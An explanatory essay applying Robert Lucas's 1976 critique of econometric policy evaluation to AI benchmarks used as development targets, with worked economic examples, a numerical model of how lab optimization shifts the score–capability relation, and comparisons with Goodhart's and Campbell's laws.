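# The Lucas critique applied to AI benchmarks used as development targets

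## What Lucas argued in 1976, and what an AI benchmark is

The Lucas critique is an argument about using past data to predict the effects of a new economic policy. In the 1960s and early 1970s, economists fitted equations to an economy's past, such as the relation between inflation and unemployment, and used them to predict the effects of a different policy. The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that these equations described how people behaved under the old policy. Under a new policy people make different choices, so the equations change and the prediction fails. In *Lucas Critique*, Ljungqvist (2018) gives the classic case as the belief that governments could exploit the trade-off between inflation and unemployment seen in past data.

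An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. People usually treat a model's score as evidence of its capability, meaning how well it does the whole range of work that the benchmark is meant to represent. This depends on a statistical relation between score and capability (the score–capability relation), which observers can learn only from existing models. But AI laboratories also see the scores, and they build their next models partly to raise them. Lucas's argument gives a reason to doubt that the relation still holds for those new models.

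### Items, scores and harnesses

An item is a single task or question in a benchmark. MMLU, a benchmark whose results technology executives have cited to shareholders, has 14,042 items, all college-level multiple-choice questions, according to Moritz Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. One item is about US GDP per head in 1850 and offers four answers, from about $300 to about $15,000. Nathan Lambert reproduces it in his 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* and describes it as closer to internet trivia than to intelligence, though he adds that MMLU tracked quite well what models had learned from text.

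The simplest scoring rule is the share of items the model gets right. Programming benchmarks need a more elaborate rule. SWE-bench Verified consists of problem reports from popular Python projects, which the model has to resolve by changing the code. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) explains, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any others.

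A percentage score on a benchmark can measure two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on the questions in the benchmark from accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. Two models may differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. Capability extends beyond both measures. A software company wants a model that can repair its own software, including the parts for which nobody wrote a test, and has little use for one that can only solve more problems in the style of SWE-bench.

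The score also depends on the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools and software used to run a model on a test. A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text, so for a programming test it needs instructions, access to files, a way to run code and a loop that lets it try again. Lambert cites an extreme case from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments. In one environment, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with one built by hand for the purpose.

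### Training data, test data and leaderboards

Benchmarks are older than language models. Researchers originally split a body of data into a training set and a test set. Model builders could use the training set however they liked, and researchers ranked the resulting models on the test set in a public table called a leaderboard. According to statistical theory, test sets should be kept private, because a builder who can consult one repeatedly will end up fitting a model to it. Machine-learning researchers put their test sets on the internet instead, and Hardt reports that the popular ones drew millions of downloads and evaluations.

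Competition over benchmarks has not, on the whole, ruined them, though the theory implies that it should have. Image-recognition researchers competed mainly on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for nearly a decade. Hardt reports that models which ranked higher on ImageNet also ranked higher on many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different and noisier dataset, trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, and got the same order. Accuracy scores did not carry over between datasets, even similar ones. Anyone who expects benchmarks to fail under pressure has to explain why ImageNet's rankings stayed informative through years of intense competition over a fixed test.

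Language models departed from that design. Their training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, the lab trains it to follow instructions and solve problems, using worked examples, people's judgements of its answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. In 2023 and 2024, according to Lambert, labs came to use post-training to improve mathematics, programming and factual accuracy as well as conversation.

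Language models compared on a benchmark no longer share a training set, and outsiders do not know what any of them were trained on. In ImageNet's day, competing models were trained on the same photographs. Today one language model may rank above another because it was trained on far more material resembling the test. Hardt compares this to an exam where the worse student has crammed harder.

### How a score becomes a development target

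A development target is a benchmark whose score a lab tries to raise when it builds a model. A lab training a model has to choose a data mixture, dozens of numerical settings, and which of many intermediate versions to release. It needs a quick, repeatable way to compare the options, and benchmarks provide one. Lambert tells students that all the training decisions in his course rest on benchmark numbers. He says teams inside the labs "hillclimb" on about 50 evaluations, meaning they make changes, keep those that raise the scores, and repeat. At the end, they publish results on a subset that outsiders know.

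Anthropic gives similar advice in a guide for companies that build AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. It advises teams to start with tasks their agent mostly fails, so that they have "a hill to climb". The guide also describes evaluations as a channel between product staff and researchers that defines "metrics researchers can optimize against".

Working to raise a benchmark score is not dishonest. If the tasks are good, a lab that does so ends up with a better model, and the ImageNet record suggests that this happens. But outsiders can't easily tell how a lab achieved a given score. Lambert points out that no lab discloses which public benchmarks it worked to raise and which it left alone until the end. Two labs can publish the same score on the same benchmark even if one spent months on that kind of task and the other never looked at it. Whether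 the two scores mean the same thing depends on what the first lab did during those months.

### The model Lucas attacked

Lucas's 1976 paper began when the economist Karl Brunner asked him for a survey of the evidence on the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment. Lucas presented a first draft at a conference in Rochester in April 1973. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) recounts this history and describes how the curve stopped fitting American data. Until the end of the 1960s, high inflation had gone together with low unemployment. Then both rose, with inflation reaching 12% in December 1974 and unemployment 9% in 1975.

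Lucas wrote the standard method of the time as one equation:

y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t) )

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, such as output, prices and employment. The term x(t) covers outside forces acting on the economy, including whatever the government controls, and ε(t) is a random shock. F is the form of the equations, which the economist picks in advance. The parameters θ are numbers such as the fraction of an extra dollar of income that households spend, and the economist estimates them from past data.

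An economist who has estimated θ can use it to compare two tax policies. They write down a future path for x under each policy, compute the resulting paths of y, and compare them. The comparison makes sense only if θ is the same under both policies.

Lucas argued that even if economists knew the true θ exactly, it would be different after a change of policy, because θ summarises people's decisions. Households decide how much to spend and firms how much to invest, based partly on what they expect to happen later. Holding θ fixed while x changes assumes that people's expectations about taxes and prices stay the same even though the actual behaviour of taxes and prices has changed.

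His consumption example shows the mechanism at its simplest. Suppose people spend a constant share of what they believe is their long-run income, which they estimate from a weighted average of their present and past earnings. An economist who observes them for years will find that an equation with those weights predicts their spending well. If the government then announces a permanent, fixed supplement to everyone's income, people who believe the announcement will immediately raise their spending by the same share of the supplement. But the equation predicts a slow rise over several years, because the supplement enters the average of present and past incomes only gradually. People still decide how much to spend in the same way, but past earnings are no longer their best guide to future income.

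In place of the standard equation Lucas proposed a pair:

x(t) = G( y(t), λ, η(t) )

y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t) )

The first equation describes policy as a rule, defined by the numbers λ, for how the government acts given the state of the economy, apart from a random disturbance η. A change of policy is a change in λ. It affects the economy by altering both x and θ, but the old method accounted only for the change in x. A regime is a period in which λ stays the same, so that people face the same rules and rewards.

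Lucas described the whole essay as an elaboration of "a single syllogism". An economic model consists of people's best decision rules, and those rules change when the circumstances they respond to change, so a change in policy changes the model. Ragnar Frisch in 1938 and Trygve Haavelmo, in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), had anticipated the idea by calling a relation autonomous to the degree that it holds when other parts of the system change. Haavelmo's example of a relation with little autonomy was the one between a car's throttle and its top speed. A driver can measure that relation precisely on a flat, dry road, but it may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes.

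The syllogism establishes that θ changes, but not by how much. If the change were small, the old method would have been good enough for most purposes. Lucas addresses the size of the error in his worked examples.

### A tax credit that firms expect to end

Governments sometimes let firms deduct part of the price of new machinery from their taxes to encourage investment during a slump. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effects of these tax credits in 1967 with a method that Lucas called the state of the art "at its best". They assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But a credit meant to fight a slump is deliberately temporary, to make firms buy now instead of later.

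The difference matters because a firm that buys a machine this year still owns most of it next year, and what remains is worth whatever an equivalent new machine costs then. Lucas uses a cost of capital of 0.14 and depreciation of 0.15 a year. At those rates, a firm that buys a machine for $100 has tied up $114 after a year, counting the cost of capital, and holds a machine worth $85, so the year's use has cost it $29.

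With a 10% credit, the firm pays $90 for the machine, which comes to $102.60 after a year. (The 10% is only for illustration and does not affect the ratios below.) If the credit is permanent, the used machine has to compete with new ones that also sell at a discount, so it is worth only $76.50. The year's use then costs $26.10, a saving of $2.90. If the credit ends after this year, the used machine is worth the full $85, and the year's use costs $17.60, a saving of $11.40. The temporary credit is therefore about four times as strong an inducement as the permanent one.

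Lucas went a step further and supposed that credits come and go. Let q be the probability of a credit next year when there is none this year, and p the probability of a credit next year when there is one this year. The rise in the stock of machinery that firms want, when the credit switches on, is then proportional to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is the cost of capital and δ the rate of depreciation. With a permanent and unforeseen credit (q = 0, p = 1) this comes to r + δ, or 0.29, which is the Hall–Jorgenson case. With a credit that the government offers often but never for two years running (q near 1, p near 0) it comes to 2 + r − δ, or 1.99. The ratio is about 7. For a more realistic case Lucas took a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one (q = 0.2, p = 0). That gives 1.31, and a ratio of about 4.5.

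| What firms expect | Year's cost of a $100 machine, credit off | Year's cost, credit on | Saving | Relative to the standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit is permanent once introduced | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 | 1 |
| Credit lasts one year and never returns | $29.00 | $17.60 | $11.40 | 3.9 |
| Credit is off for five years on average, then on for one | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 | 4.5 |
| Credit comes often and never lasts | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 | 6.9 |

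The first column of costs shows that in the last two cases machinery costs more than $29 even in years without a credit, because a firm that buys now risks seeing the price fall later. Offering credits occasionally therefore discourages investment in the years between them. For that reason Lucas warned that his formula measures the effect of switching the credit on within a regime where credits come and go. It doesn't measure the effect of moving to that regime from one with no credits, which is different.

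The ratios are approximate because they assume that firms adjust completely within a year. Lucas thought a more realistic delay would make the figure of 4.5 somewhat smaller, but he still concluded that the true stimulus might well be several times the standard estimate. Better data of the same kind would not have corrected the standard estimate, because the error came from what the method assumed about firms' expectations.

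### The Phillips curve

The second example concerns the relation the paper was originally meant to survey. Lucas used output instead of unemployment; the two usually move in opposite directions.

Suppose a good is sold in many separate markets, and each seller sees the price in only one. When that price rises, demand may have shifted towards that market, in which case it is profitable to produce more. Or all prices may be rising together, in which case the seller is no better off and has no reason to produce more. The seller cannot tell which has happened and has to guess from experience.

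Let τ² be the variance of prices between markets, and σ² the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If general prices are steady (σ² small), a rise in the local price is probably a real shift in demand. If general prices jump about (σ² large), it is probably just inflation. The best guess attributes the fraction τ²/(σ² + τ²) of any unexpected rise to local demand. If β is the strength with which sellers respond to a real improvement in their price, then over the whole economy

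output above trend = [ βτ²/(σ² + τ²) ] × (price level − expected price level)

The expression in square brackets is the slope of the output–inflation relation. In a country where τ² and σ² are both 1, the slope is β/2. If a new government manages demand more erratically and σ² rises to 4 while τ² stays at 1, the slope falls to β/5, and the same burst of unexpected inflation produces two-fifths as much extra output as before. The line becomes flatter on a graph with output on the vertical axis, but steeper on the usual Phillips curve graph, which has inflation on that axis. Sellers have the same technology and tastes as before, but they have learned to infer less from a higher price.

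The level of the relation also shifts, which mattered more for policy in the 1970s. Suppose σ² is still 1, β is 1, and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so people expect 2%. In a year when inflation reaches 4%, output is 1% above trend. An economist who plots the data finds a stable line, with each extra point of inflation accompanied by an extra half point of output. The government decides to run inflation at 4% permanently, expecting output to stay 1% above trend. But once people expect 4% inflation, it no longer surprises anyone, and output returns to trend even though the trade-off did appear in the earlier data.

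Economists call the slope a reduced-form relation, meaning one that appears in data as the result of people's choices and may shift when those choices do. A structural parameter is a quantity, such as a cost or a technical possibility, that the economist assumes will stay the same when policy changes. β is a structural parameter because it depends on things like how well goods keep in storage. Lucas treated τ² the same way because he saw no reason for demand policy to alter it systematically. A relation has policy invariance if it stays the same when policy changes. The slope lacks policy invariance because its formula includes σ², which depends on what the government does.

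Both examples assume rational expectations, the hypothesis that people's forecasts match the true probabilities. The numbers depend on that hypothesis, but the objection does not, because θ shifts whenever people respond to the new policy in some systematic way. Goutsmedt and colleagues stress that rational expectations were one possible solution to the problem, not part of the problem itself, although readers have often conflated the two.

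### Forecasting and policy evaluation

Lucas repeatedly acknowledged that the models he criticized were good at forecasting. He wrote of their "remarkable success" and expected them to improve. But he concluded that a government could learn nothing useful about the consequences of its choices from simulations with the same models, because forecasting and evaluating policy place different requirements on a model.

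To forecast next quarter's output, an economist needs θ to be about the same next quarter as it is now. That is a reasonable assumption while the regime lasts, and there are ways to track θ if it drifts. Lucas observed that forecasters did track it, despite what their textbooks taught. They rarely used the available data for 1929 to 1946, although more data should always help if θ is fixed. They re-estimated their equations often, and when an equation had predicted too high for several quarters, they lowered its constant term by the average error. Such adjustments made the Wharton model's forecasts more accurate than its published equations alone would have been.

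Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had shown how to formalize the practice. In their scheme, θ takes a small random step each period, and the forecaster gives recent observations the most weight. Short-range forecasts from such a model can be very good, since θ has had little time to move. Over a long horizon, the steps accumulate and the uncertainty grows without limit. Accurate short-range forecasts are therefore no evidence that the model can compare two policies over ten years. Lucas did not attribute all of the drift to people's responses to policy. He noted that technological change also moves the parameters, and would do so under any government.

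Lucas also rejected the idea that θ responds slowly enough for the old equations to stay roughly right for the first few quarters of a new policy. If a government announces a temporary surcharge on income tax, households see that their long-run income has hardly changed and keep spending much as before. Spending as a share of after-tax income jumps immediately, so the forecast is wrong from the first quarter.

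Instead of using the old method, an economist can in principle estimate θ(λ), the way behaviour depends on the policy rule, and use it to predict behaviour under a rule that nobody has tried. Lucas thought this was harder than the usual practice but entirely feasible, provided that the people affected know the rule. If a government changes course through a series of unannounced decisions, people discover the new pattern only gradually and may at first mistake it for noise. Their behaviour then shifts in ways that no economist can predict from past data. Lucas saw this difficulty in the American investment credit of 1962. To assess it properly, an economist would have to know what rule corporations believed the government was following, and the credit was so new that they may not have had a settled belief. He advised that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take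 the latter into their confidence".

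## The argument applied to benchmarks, premise by premise

Lucas wrote about governments, firms and households, but his syllogism applies to any reduced-form relation. Economists have already applied it to machine learning. Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an airline that trains an algorithm on its past sales to learn how sensitive passengers are to the price of a business-class seat. This works with enough data. But some passengers buy economy tickets when business class is expensive, hoping that their frequent-flier status will get them a free upgrade. If the airline changes its upgrade rules, their odds of an upgrade change, and so does their sensitivity to the price. The airline cannot tell from its old sales data how large that change will be. Fernández-Villaverde argues that it needs an economic model with parameters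 that do not depend on the upgrade rules, such as passengers' aversion to risk.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, quote a later version of this argument and apply it. In their model, a statistician fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated data and publishes the formula, and people who want a favourable prediction then manipulate their own data. *The AI Economist*, a paper on designing taxes with simulated taxpayers, also cites Lucas for the point that historical data do not capture how people respond to policy.

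In all three works, machine learning is a tool for studying or governing people. AI benchmarks instead measure the models themselves, and the labs that build the models respond to the benchmarks. Nobody appears to have applied Lucas's critique by name to this case, so the mapping is a reconstruction from his text.

### Labs as agents, rewards as policy

The firms in Lucas's tax-credit example decide how much machinery to buy based on the credits they expect. Labs decide how to use limited computing power, staff time and training data. Some of their work improves a model across the whole range of tasks a benchmark represents, while benchmark-specific effort raises the score on one benchmark more than it raises capability. How labs divide their resources between the two is their decision rule.

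The policy is the set of rewards attached to the score. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) lists conference papers, citations and media attention as the rewards for a state-of-the-art result. A commercial lab can also hope for customers and investors. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences, adds that policy and regulatory frameworks increasingly refer to benchmarks.

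| Part of the argument | Lucas's tax credit | AI benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Firms | Labs |
| Policy | How often the government offers a credit, and for how long | The rewards attached to a score |
| Decision rule | How much machinery to buy | How to divide effort between the benchmark and wider capability |
| Reduced-form relation | The response of investment to a credit | The score–capability relation |
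| Structural parameters | The cost of capital and the rate of depreciation | What it costs a lab to raise the score by each route |

The argument fits benchmarks imperfectly in a few places. A tax credit has a rate and a starting date, but no single body sets the rewards for a benchmark score, and nobody announces when they change. A new regime begins when buyers, journalists or officials start to care more about the score, and outsiders may notice this only much later.

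Capability is also harder to observe than investment. An economist can look up how much machinery firms bought, but nobody can directly measure how well a model does the whole range of work. Many people who rely on the relation between score and capability have therefore never estimated it. They use a rule of thumb instead, such as that any model above a certain score can handle a certain job. A rule of thumb can go out of date just as an equation can, but its users keep no record of forecast errors that would show when it has.

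Finally, expectations matter less to AI labs than to the firms in Lucas's argument, which respond to what they think the government will do next year. A lab responds mostly to rewards that already exist, although it has to guess which benchmarks people will care about by the time its model is ready. This difference weakens the argument only a little, because Lucas's objection does not depend on any particular theory of expectations.

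### The three premises

Lucas's syllogism then becomes an argument with three premises:

1. The score–capability relation depends on how labs divide their effort between a benchmark and everything else.
2. When a benchmark becomes a development target, labs change that division.
3. The new division moves the score and capability in different proportions from before.

If all three are true, a relation estimated under the old rewards gives wrong estimates of capability under the new ones. The last premise is easy to overlook. If a lab moves half its staff onto a benchmark, but everything they do to raise the score also raises capability by the usual amount, the old relation still works.

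The conclusion is only about the relation between benchmark scores and capability. Capability may still be improving quickly, even if the old relation exaggerates the improvement. Fodor, who also draws on tests designed to make models fail, goes further, concluding that benchmark performance is not a reliable indicator of a language model's general abilities. The three premises do not support so broad a claim, because a relation that has changed may still be informative to someone who re-estimates it.

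### A numerical example

Let S be a model's score, C its capability measured on the same scale, and G the part of the score that is specific to the benchmark:

S = C + G

Suppose that C and G are independent and normally distributed across models. Before anyone targets the benchmark, C has a mean of 50 and a variance of 100. G has a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, because even then some models happen to suit the format of the test better than others. The best estimate of a model's capability, given its score, is

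estimated C = mean C + b × (S − mean S), where b = Var(C) / [Var(C) + Var(G)]

The slope b has the same form as the fraction in Lucas's Phillips curve. His sellers saw one price and had to guess how much of a rise came from local demand, just as a buyer of AI sees one score and has to guess how much of it reflects capability. Here b is 100/125, or 0.8. A model that scores 70 is 20 points above the average of 50, so its estimated capability is 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 66.

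Now the benchmark becomes a target. Labs' efforts add 10 points to the average score, and because some labs try much harder than others, the variance of G rises to 100. Capability doesn't change. The average score is now 60 and the slope is 100/200, or 0.5. A score of 70 implies a capability of 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 55, but the old formula gives 66.

Suppose labs have also made real progress, so that mean capability rises to 58. The average model now scores 68. The old formula estimates its capability as 50 + 0.8 × 18 = 64.4, but its actual capability is 58.

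That error of 6.4 points combines two opposite errors. The 10 points of benchmark-specific gain add 0.8 × 10 = 8 points to the estimate. But the old formula also treats part of any above-average score as a quirk of the test, so it counts only 6.4 of the 8 points by which capability rose, which lowers the estimate by 1.6. Even if no lab had worked on the benchmark, progress alone would have made the formula underestimate capability slightly.

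Only 8 points of the 18-point rise in the average score are real improvement. Taking the rise at face value therefore gives more than twice the real improvement, while dismissing it all as test preparation misses those 8 points. The average score alone cannot show how much of the rise is real, because 68 is equally consistent with a mean capability of 68 and no benchmark-specific gain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same difficulty with public benchmarks, calling it unclear whether the pattern reflects "genuine capability convergence or optimization toward a common target".

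The closest published relative of this example comes from Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, who write the score of model i as

s(i) = q(i) + ξ(i) + ε(i)/B

Here q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic bias from causes such as contamination or strategic optimization, ε is noise, and B is the benchmark's validity. The noise variance is σ²/B², so halving B quadruples the variance, the same increase as from 25 to 100 in the example above.

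Esposito and Zhang build B from individual items. An item contributes most when its difficulty is close to the ability of the leading models, and less if it has leaked into training data or developers have optimized for it. B therefore falls even if no lab responds to the benchmark, because models improve until most items are too easy. Lucas's critique covers only the part of the fall caused by labs' responses. Esposito and Zhang take each item's exposure as given. The decision makers in their model are benchmark producers, who choose how much to invest in good items, so a full version of the Lucas argument has to add the labs' choices.

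### Level and slope

In the example, targeting changed the relationship between score and capability in two ways. It raised scores by 10 points on average, which is a shift in level, and it made the benchmark-specific part of the score vary more between models, which reduced the slope. If every lab had gained exactly 10 points, the slope would have stayed at 0.8 and a score of 70 would imply a capability of 58. The shift in level therefore accounts for 8 of the 11 points in the fall from 66 to 55.

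The shift in level doesn't affect comparisons between models, though, because if every model gains 10 points, the gaps between them stay the same. For two models whose scores are 10 points apart, the table also gives the expected gap in capability and the probability that the higher scorer is more capable.

| Situation | Average score | Slope | Capability implied by a score of 70 | Capability gap implied by a 10-point lead | Chance that the leader is more capable |
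|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before targeting | 50 | 0.8 | 66 | 8 | 90% |
| Every lab gains the same 10 points | 60 | 0.8 | 58 | 8 | 90% |
| Labs gain 10 points on average, unevenly | 60 | 0.5 | 55 | 5 | 69% |
| The same, and mean capability rises by 8 | 68 | 0.5 | 59 | 5 | 69% |

An observer who knows that all scores have risen by 10 points can correct for it by subtracting 10. If scores have risen unevenly, the observer can re-estimate the slope and get unbiased estimates again, but these estimates are less precise than before. The standard deviation of a model's true capability, given its score, rises from about 4.5 points to about 7.

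Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a real case from image recognition. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another collection of labelled images. On the new ImageNet test, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost exactly the same order. Koyejo concludes that a benchmark can be a poor measure of how well models perform and still rank them well. The new test was also harder, so the drop may not be due to targeting at all.

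Koyejo cautions that a fresh draw from the same task shows only that rankings survive a change of items. They may not survive when some labs train for the task much more than others do, which is when the variance of G grows.

In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, when the cost of doctoring a figure depends on the absolute size of the change, everyone exaggerates by the same amount, and the statistician can correct for this by lowering the formula's intercept. When the cost depends on the percentage change, people exaggerate in proportion to their true figure, and the statistician has to lower the slope. The lower slope loses no information. If every lab's score were exactly 1.2 times its model's capability, the slope of capability on score would be 0.83, and the scores would still rank the models perfectly. A lower slope makes comparisons less reliable only when labs inflate their scores to different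 degrees for reasons unrelated to their models' capability, which Hennessy and Goodhart rule out by assuming that everyone faces the same known costs.

### Labs chase many benchmarks at once

The first premise, that the relation depends on how labs divide their effort, looks weakest when a lab has many targets. A team that works on about 50 evaluations, the number Lambert gives, has little time for the quirks of any one of them. Fifty benchmarks may also cover much of what people want a model to do, which would make effort on benchmarks harder to distinguish from effort on wider capability.

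Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide evidence for this objection. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted an equation that gives each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100% as its capability rises past the benchmark's difficulty. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the capability number explains on average 81% of the variation.

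The same number also predicts a separate measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a human would need. It explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare. SWE-bench Verified gave worse predictions than guessing the average. These comparisons rest on few models.

Combining benchmarks helps because the benchmark-specific parts partly cancel out. In the example, G has a variance of 100, so averaging ten benchmarks with independent Gs reduces the benchmark-specific variance to 10. The slope rises from 0.5 to 0.91, which is higher than the single benchmark's slope before anyone targeted it.

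But averaging cancels only the part of G that differs between benchmarks. Nearly all benchmarks consist of self-contained, clearly stated tasks with answers that can be scored, so a lab that gets better at this kind of task in general will gain on all of them at once. If the Gs have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten keeps a variance of 55 and the slope reaches only 0.65. Adding more benchmarks of the same sort can never raise it above 0.67. Averaging also doesn't remove a shift in level, since if all ten scores are 10 points too high, their average is too. The single number that Ho and colleagues estimate would include any such shared gain, because it can't be distinguished from capability using benchmark scores alone.

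The objection is therefore a stronger defense of averages over varied benchmarks than of any single score. Ho and colleagues' exceptions show how much a lab's priorities can matter for one benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability number predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for work with images. These results are evidence that effort shapes scores, but extra work on programming may well have made the models better at it, in which case a high score on a programming test is accurate.

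### Many benchmarks were targets from the start

The second premise, that labs respond when a benchmark becomes a target, assumes that it wasn't one before. But machine-learning benchmarks are competitions by design. The definition in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* includes letting model builders compete. Freiesleben and Zezulka, in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), recount that benchmarks began as a tool for funding decisions, and that the case for a new algorithm now depends largely on beating the best existing score. If developers worked to raise a score from the day a benchmark appeared, there was never an untargeted period in which to estimate a relation that targeting could later break.

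However, Lucas's argument does not require a period when nobody targeted the benchmark. Every government he discussed already had a policy, and he compared one policy rule with another, such as a permanent tax credit with an intermittent one. The equivalent for benchmarks is a change in how much a high score is worth. Researchers who compete for publications are already under some pressure to fit their models to a test, but a company whose sales depend on the score is under more pressure and has far more money to spend on raising it.

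Koyejo distinguishes between uses of a score, and the stakes can rise when the use changes. A development team can use a benchmark to see whether its latest change helped, and if the score is misleading, the team loses a training run. The same score may later help a buyer or a regulator decide whether a system is fit for use. Koyejo warns that developers optimize against whatever threshold regulators write into a rule. Even a benchmark that was a target from the start can move from one regime to another when buyers or regulators begin to use its scores.

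One implication of the objection favours benchmarks. If the rewards for a score have been the same all along, the relation should be stable, however much effort labs put into raising the score. In the example, if G had had a variance of 100 from the beginning, the slope would always have been 0.5, and anyone who estimated it properly would have got the right answer. Lucas granted economic forecasters the same point.

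The remaining objection is practical. Without a period of low pressure, researchers have no clean baseline and must find another comparison. They could compare different benchmarks at the same point in time. Ho and colleagues searched publications from eight labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and found that 26 of 41 benchmarks had a reported result from at least one lab. The other 15 can roughly represent benchmarks that labs had less reason to target.

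### Training for the test may be the cheapest way to gain the skill

The third premise fails if the easiest way to raise a score is to make the model more capable. This seems plausible for a broad test such as MMLU. A lab that does not train on the test questions has few ways to raise its score other than teaching its model a great deal about many subjects. Similarly, training a model on thousands of varied software problems, with tests to check the solutions, prepares it for practical programming work as well as for SWE-bench.

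*What Do Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (Goel, 2026) argues that evaluations end up measuring the simplest way to improve performance on them. If the simplest way is to learn the skill, targeting the benchmark raises the score and capability together. But if there is an easier way, such as contamination or practice on the test's narrow format, labs have a reason to take it, and the score rises by more than capability does. The premise is therefore likely to be true of some benchmarks and false of others. Shortcuts are harder to take on a broad, varied test whose items developers have not seen.

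Fodor offers evidence that shortcuts are often available. Practice or coaching on parts of an IQ test does both kinds of damage, raising people's scores on those parts and making the test less predictive of how they do on other tasks. Fodor expects the effect to be larger for language models, because a developer can adapt a model to a task far more thoroughly than a tutor can adapt a person. He also cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models on the training portions of question-answering and text-comprehension datasets. Performance doubled, but training on some benchmarks lowered performance on others. Such narrow training raises one score out of proportion to general ability, though a lab that wants to sell a general-purpose model has good reason to avoid a version that gets worse at everything else.

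A test that Ho and colleagues ran on their own data favours the objection. They took 9 benchmarks on which labs had reported results and 10 on which they had not, all from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be of similar difficulty, and estimated each model's capability separately from each group. If labs had gained much from benchmark-specific effort, models should look more capable on the reported benchmarks. They did, but by only 0.12 units, which is two to three months of progress at the leading models' rate of about 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks produced differences of this size fairly often, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37, so the gap may be due to chance.

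This is good evidence against the view that reported scores are mostly test preparation, but weaker evidence against a moderate version of the third premise. A published result is a poor sign of where a lab put its effort, since labs do not disclose which benchmarks they worked to improve on. Ho and colleagues also left out systems built specially for one benchmark, such as the many agents designed for SWE-bench Verified, where benchmark-specific gains are likely to be largest. Their method also estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same scores. If labs' efforts had raised every model's scores equally on the reported benchmarks, those benchmarks would have looked easier and the comparison would have shown no effect.

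## How the argument differs from Goodhart's law, overfitting and invalid tests

Critics of AI benchmarks often cite Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, apply it to training on data that contains the test items, to selective reporting of results, and to tuning a model towards the preferences of its judges. These problems have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, new test items help if the old ones leaked into the training data, but not if a lab has trained its model on thousands of similar items.

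### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart advised the Bank of England on monetary policy from 1968 to 1985. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls estimating how much money people in Britain would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relation looked stable, which suggested that the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending, and the new system began in 1971. Within two years, broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, was growing far faster than the relation implied, although the relation for narrow money still held. Similar relations failed in most developed countries at about that time. Almost everywhere, the relation failed worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

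Goodhart joked at a conference in Australia in 1975 that a statistical regularity observed by economists "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Marilyn Strathern wrote the familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre (2000) identifies a 1997 article on audit in British universities as the source of her discussion.

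Strathern's version is broader than Goodhart's because it covers any measure, while Goodhart was writing about a relation between something the authorities could steer and something they cared about. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that a thermostat targets the same room temperature it measures, and that temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is meant to control. Goodhart's problem arises when the target is only a proxy. A company that needed exactly the tasks in a benchmark done could safely target the score, but benchmarks are usually proxies, so Goodhart's original wording suits them better.

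According to Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is supposed to monitor. The second effect goes beyond Lucas's argument, which concerns only what can be inferred about capability from a score. Applied to benchmarks, it would mean that labs neglect useful work because it doesn't raise their scores, leaving their models worse than they could have been.

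### What Lucas adds

In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (reposted 2018), Goodhart calls his law a "throwaway line" that, unlike the Lucas critique, had no deeper analysis behind it. Goodhart's law only states that relations tend to break, whereas Lucas explained why. In his explanation, people's decisions help to produce a relation, and it breaks when those decisions change. This implies a remedy, which is to model the decisions.

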